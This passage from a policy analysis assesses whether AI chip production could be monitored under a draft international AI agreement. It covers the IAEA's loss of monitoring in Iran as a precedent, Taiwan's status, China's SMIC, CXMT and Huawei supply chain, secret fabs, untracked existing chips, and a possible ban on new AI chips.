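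The monitoring lasted about five years. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its own commitments a year later. On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped implementing them altogether. It agreed to leave the agency's cameras running for a few months and hand over the data later, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). That arrangement lapsed in June 2021. An incident at a workshop in Karaj destroyed one of the agency's four cameras, and Iran removed them all. The destroyed camera's footage was still missing when Iran moved rotor and bellows production to Isfahan in early 2022, as Israel Hayom's *IAEA Iran moves centrifuge parts production out of disputed site* (2022) reported. In June 2022, Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal.

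Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, because Iran's separate NPT safeguards agreement gave them access. Until the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, they could count the more than 20,000 centrifuges installed there, but they no longer knew how many others Iran had made. An official told Reuters that in 2024, inspectors at the underground Fordow plant watched trucks deliver advanced centrifuges and had no idea where they had come from.

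The IAEA reported in 2025 that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and could not restore it. In June 2026 it could provide no information on how many centrifuges Iran had or whether Iran was still making them. By November, Iran had still not let inspectors into a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, declared the year before, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Without a production record, the agency cannot work out how many centrifuges might be there.

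Chip monitors could end up in the same position. If they lost access to a fab for a year, they could still count the chips in declared data centers, but they could not tell how many chips the fab had made during that year or where the rest had gone. Inspectors could not recover that number later unless the fab had kept honest records. The uncertainty would shrink as the missing chips aged, since AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a state attempting breakout would not need that long. An annex could reduce the risk by requiring camera data to be sent out of the country as it is recorded, so that a government could not withhold the footage afterward.

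### Controls on transfers

Scher and colleagues also list several agreements as precedents for Article VI's trade rules. Under Article III of the NPT, members may supply nuclear material and specially designed equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material involved is subject to safeguards. Article VI similarly lets members trade in AI chips on condition that monitors can track them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans transferring chemical weapons to anyone and restricts trade in listed chemicals. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates limits on exports that could help a weapons program.

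During the Cold War, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted Western exports, including semiconductors, to communist countries. Of the precedents, CoCom covered the goods most similar to AI chips, but it was one bloc's embargo on its rival, while Article VI would need the United States and China to enforce the same controls together.

All these arrangements mainly cover exports. The equipment rule in Article VI would give a rival power a veto over machine sales between companies in the same country, which none of these arrangements does.

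### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could hardly join the agreement as an ordinary member. China, which would run the agreement with the United States, considers Taiwan part of its territory.

If Taiwan stayed outside the agreement, Article VI would work badly, because the most important fabs in the world would be short of new machines and would not be monitored. Members would normally have to refuse Taiwan AI chips and the equipment to make them, so the Netherlands could not easily sell a lithography machine to TSMC. South Korean memory makers would need at least the CTB's authorization to send HBM to a packaging plant in Taiwan. Taiwan would have no duty to admit inspectors or to report where its chips went.

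Scher and colleagues propose to monitor Taiwan's chip production under an arrangement modeled on its nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has repeatedly declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a trilateral agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about chips and open its fabs to routine and surprise inspections. A declaration alone would not lift the presumption of denial, so Article VI of the draft agreement would also need an explicit exception or a clause that treats Taiwan as a member for trade.

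The nuclear arrangement was easier to set up than a chip arrangement would be. It dates from 1971, when the government in Taipei had already signed the NPT and was only then losing China's seat at the United Nations. When Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984, it only had to tolerate inspections that were already under way. Beijing would have to approve a chip arrangement from the start, since it could veto any CTB decision. If the agreement treated Taiwan as a member, the equipment rule would apply there too, so TSMC would need Beijing's consent for every new lithography machine.

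## Whether chip production is concentrated enough to monitor

Scher and colleagues give four reasons to think that monitoring chip production is feasible: a few firms make the essential parts, AI chips are easy to tell from other chips, a secret supply chain would be hard to build, and monitoring would put little burden on the rest of the chip industry. These claims hold up fairly well for the chips that TSMC makes but are weaker for chips from China.

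### The firms that make the parts

According to the draft, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips are made with versions of its five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

The list of companies had hardly changed by May 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, TSMC still made the logic wafers and did the packaging for the leading American designs, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supplied the HBM. But some newer AI chips use TSMC's three-nanometer processes, so inspectors would probably have to cover more than two or three plants. NVIDIA's share is also smaller than the draft's "vast majority" suggests, at least by number of chips. The five largest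 designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about half were NVIDIA's. The smaller share matters little for Article VI, because NVIDIA's main rivals depend on the same factories.

AI chips account for most of the demand at some production steps but a small share at others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 percent of the world's HBM by value and over 90 percent of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's process for joining logic dies to HBM. Their AI chips used about 12 percent of advanced logic production. The world made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers that year, or about 9,000 a day, and these chips used roughly 1,100 a day.

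Monitoring HBM and packaging lines would therefore barely affect other chipmaking, as the draft claims. But at a logic fab, about seven wafers in eight are for other products, such as phone processors, and monitors could not let those pass unchecked because one box of wafers looks much like another. The annex could limit the burden by putting the most intrusive checks at the HBM and packaging lines. At the fab, monitors would mainly count wafers and check which masks printed them.

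### China's own supply chain

The notes on Article VI concede that China has an emerging supply chain with "some notable AI chips". Its main manufacturer of advanced logic is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), and the leading designer is Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Most of them do not use Chinese HBM:

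| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably a slower type than HBM, which a Chinese firm could supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Huawei's chips are much weaker than NVIDIA's. They total about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of NVIDIA's estimated 23 million. That is 55,000 times the draft's threshold for a covered cluster, though it may be too little to compete with NVIDIA. If 1 percent of Huawei's output went missing, those chips could in theory perform the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 32 hours.

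SMIC makes its chips without EUV machines, which the Netherlands has not let ASML sell to China. It uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and costly. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's process fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as TSMC's three-nanometer process. Tom's Hardware cited a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

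Capacity is growing nonetheless. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and said Huawei was building its own fabs. Demand has stayed ahead of supply. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) described limited manufacturing as a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), but this covers all its chips, most of which are not AI processors.

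Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring EUV machines as a key input. Monitoring only those would miss SMIC, which uses DUV machines, so the CTB would have to track the advanced ones too. Fabs around the world use DUV machines for ordinary chips, so tracking them would burden other chipmaking more than the draft suggests.

#### Memory

HBM is the hardest part for China to make in quantity. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, has produced small amounts of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM. In late October 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that CXMT would start HBM3E production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked. About 70 percent of SK Hynix's chips work. A month later, *China's memory giants have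 a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the source.

Huawei has also drawn on a stockpile. Chinese companies bought roughly 13 million foreign HBM stacks in late 2024, just before American export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips in 2026. A similar stockpile would be a problem for the agreement because loose memory stacks made before it might fall under neither Article V's register nor Article VI's tracking of new chips. Their owner could later combine them with unrecorded logic dies to make chips. The annex should require governments to declare loose HBM and logic dies when they join.

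The Ascend 950PR makes it harder to identify AI chips. MIRI counts large HBM capacity among the signs of an AI chip, but half of Huawei's 2026 output probably has none. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei calls its in-house memory HBM, so an annex that defined AI chips by their HBM would also have to define HBM. The 950PR's slower memory weakens its performance on some tasks, and Huawei designed it for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. Inspectors who read the circuit design would still recognize it as an AI chip, but those who relied on counting HBM stacks would miss it.

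#### Lithography

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is at an early stage. A laboratory in Shenzhen secretly built a prototype using second-hand parts from older ASML machines, according to a December 2025 Reuters report carried by StratNews Global. The official target is to make working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the prototype had produced no chips as of August 2026.

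In October a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype of the light source that an EUV machine needs. The prototype's output was 15 watts, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put the light source three to five years from mass production. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

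China is further along with DUV. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind. James puts its output at only five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. For now, the CTB could learn a good deal about China's future capacity by tracking ASML's sales and servicing, but it would learn less this way as Chinese toolmakers supplied more of the machines.

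### Declared fabs and secret fabs

China's supply chain would not by itself make Article VI unworkable. The agreement cannot start without China, and once China joined, the plants of SMIC, CXMT and Huawei would face the same monitoring as TSMC's. Inspectors could count wafers in Shanghai as well as in Taiwan, unless China used its veto to keep a plant off the list.

Checking a fab's records against its memory supplier's would work less well in China. An Ascend 950DT can have logic dies from SMIC, memory from CXMT and packaging from another Chinese company. If the Chinese government wanted unrecorded chips, it could have all three companies report the same false number, so inspectors would have to count for themselves at each plant. American export controls have made this problem worse by giving China a strong reason to carry out every step of production domestically. The United States could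 create the same problem if it moved every step to its own territory.

Inspectors cannot count wafers at a fab they do not know about, and even a small secret fab could be dangerous. Each Ascend 950 uses two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters, and a wafer has room for about 143 such dies. At the illustrative defect rate that Epoch AI uses for Huawei's phone chips, 35 percent of the dies would work, so one wafer would yield about 25 chips, or 13 H100-equivalents, before packaging losses. A secret line processing 100 wafers a month, about one six-hundredth of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity for 2026, could make some 15,000 H100-equivalents in a year. On paper, these could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than a day.

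The main protection against secret production is that fabs are hard to scale down. A line making 100 wafers a month needs nearly the same range of machines as one making thousands, along with very pure chemicals, experienced engineers and a supply of memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that nobody can currently build a secret fab for frontier AI chips because the plant would be too large and complex. They expect this to remain true for some years.

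The Shenzhen project is some evidence for their view. It shows that a government can hide work on a single machine, at least for a while, but that machine was a long way from a production line. It also shows that old equipment can end up in places its maker didn't intend. Article VI controls future transfers, but the CTB would also need an inventory of the machines and major parts already in circulation.

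Inspectors would have no right to enter a fab in a non-party state, even if they knew where it was. Members could refuse to sell it machines, spare parts and HBM, which would gradually weaken its ability to produce chips, but it could keep producing in the meantime. For a country that already had a working supply chain, the trade rules in Article VI would not be enough, and the coalition would have to turn to diplomacy, sanctions or the other enforcement measures in the draft.

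### The chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, including the MIRI draft. Six of them track chip production, but only three specify fab inspections. The MIRI draft doesn't specify them, presumably because it leaves monitoring methods to an annex. It is one of only two proposals that would cap chip production and control exports of fab equipment.

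MIRI concludes that governments could keep new chips under control today by tracking each one from the fab, refusing transfers to outsiders and halting production at any fab whose chips they cannot track. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether, since so few fabs are involved.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden existing chips to fail first. Using Epoch AI's data, they put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns the chips does not establish where they are. It had located only about 15 percent of the stock at specific facilities, though its search covered only large sites. Of the other 4.5 million chips, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could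 trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably spot a data center of about 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, if nobody has tried to disguise it. At 1,000, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 16, about 1/600 of the size that satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues agree that small clusters would be hard to find, and they rely on sales records, whistleblowers and domestic police to help. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone is hiding chips, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

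Koopmanschap and Barten's favorable conclusion about tracking new chips depends on the large assumptions that the tracking regime is technically sufficient and that governments implement it successfully. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their supply chain argument is based on TSMC, ASML and the three big HBM makers, and does not discuss SMIC or CXMT. They give good reason to think that tracking could work if the two governments cooperated, but do not show that the governments would cooperate.

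Good production monitoring would make hidden chips less dangerous over time, since their owners could not easily replace them as they wore out. But NVIDIA alone is adding an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, so each year without an agreement leaves more chips to find.

### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, to give the same protection, a cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 5 after one year and to less than a single H100 after three.

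This trend would also undermine fab controls. Chip production is concentrated only at the leading edge, and many more companies can make older, slower chips. As dangerous training needs less computing power, these older chips would become good enough for it. The CTB would then have more plants to monitor, and a secret fab could be smaller and simpler. Koopmanschap and Barten accept this but expect hidden data centers to become unmanageable sooner, because a secret fab would still be larger and easier to detect than the data centers that matter at the same threshold. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as an extra safeguard, which Article VI already provides for.

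Article VIII of the draft restricts research into more efficient training, to keep the required computation from falling, and research into better AI chips and fabrication methods, to keep each wafer from yielding more computing power. The CTB would classify restricted work as either banned or controlled, and controlled work could continue under monitoring. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

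Nobody knows how well such a ban would work. Koopmanschap and Barten leave its effect to future research, and an idea for better training is much easier to hide than a fab. The limits on fabrication research would also affect other products, such as phone processors, that benefit from many of the same advances. China could find these limits especially hard to accept. If the CTB banned work on finer processes and EUV machines, SMIC would remain behind TSMC for as long as the agreement lasted, and China would have agreed to preserve a gap that American export controls helped create.

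### A ban on new AI chips

Scher and colleagues say that governments could ban all new AI chips if they could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. There would then be no legal new chips to divert on the way to a data center, and any new AI chip that inspectors found would be a violation. Inspectors could seal most HBM and CoWoS lines, since these are used for little besides AI chips. They would still have to visit logic fabs to check that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

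A ban would also lengthen breakout time, though perhaps by less than the draft's estimate of a decade or more, which assumes that governments also dismantle existing chips and the supply chain. Under a production ban alone, a state could still use the chips it had until they wore out. If its fabs stayed open to make phone processors, it could also switch them back to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before an AI chip ships, and SMIC's full cycle takes about eight months. A state that had kept its masks, memory plants and packaging lines might therefore have new AI chips within a year of leaving the agreement. To get a decade of warning, governments would have to tear down factories that the rest of the electronics industry needs.

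Halting production would forgo whatever good the new chips could do in running existing AI models and in other permitted uses. Scher and colleagues therefore prefer monitored production. They think governments can track chips and verify their use, so they do not consider a longer breakout time clearly worth the loss. Their preference depends on that belief, and the halt rule in paragraph 2 of Article VI covers plants where it might prove wrong. If Beijing refused to let inspectors into a Huawei fab, for example, the rule would in effect ban AI chips from that fab.
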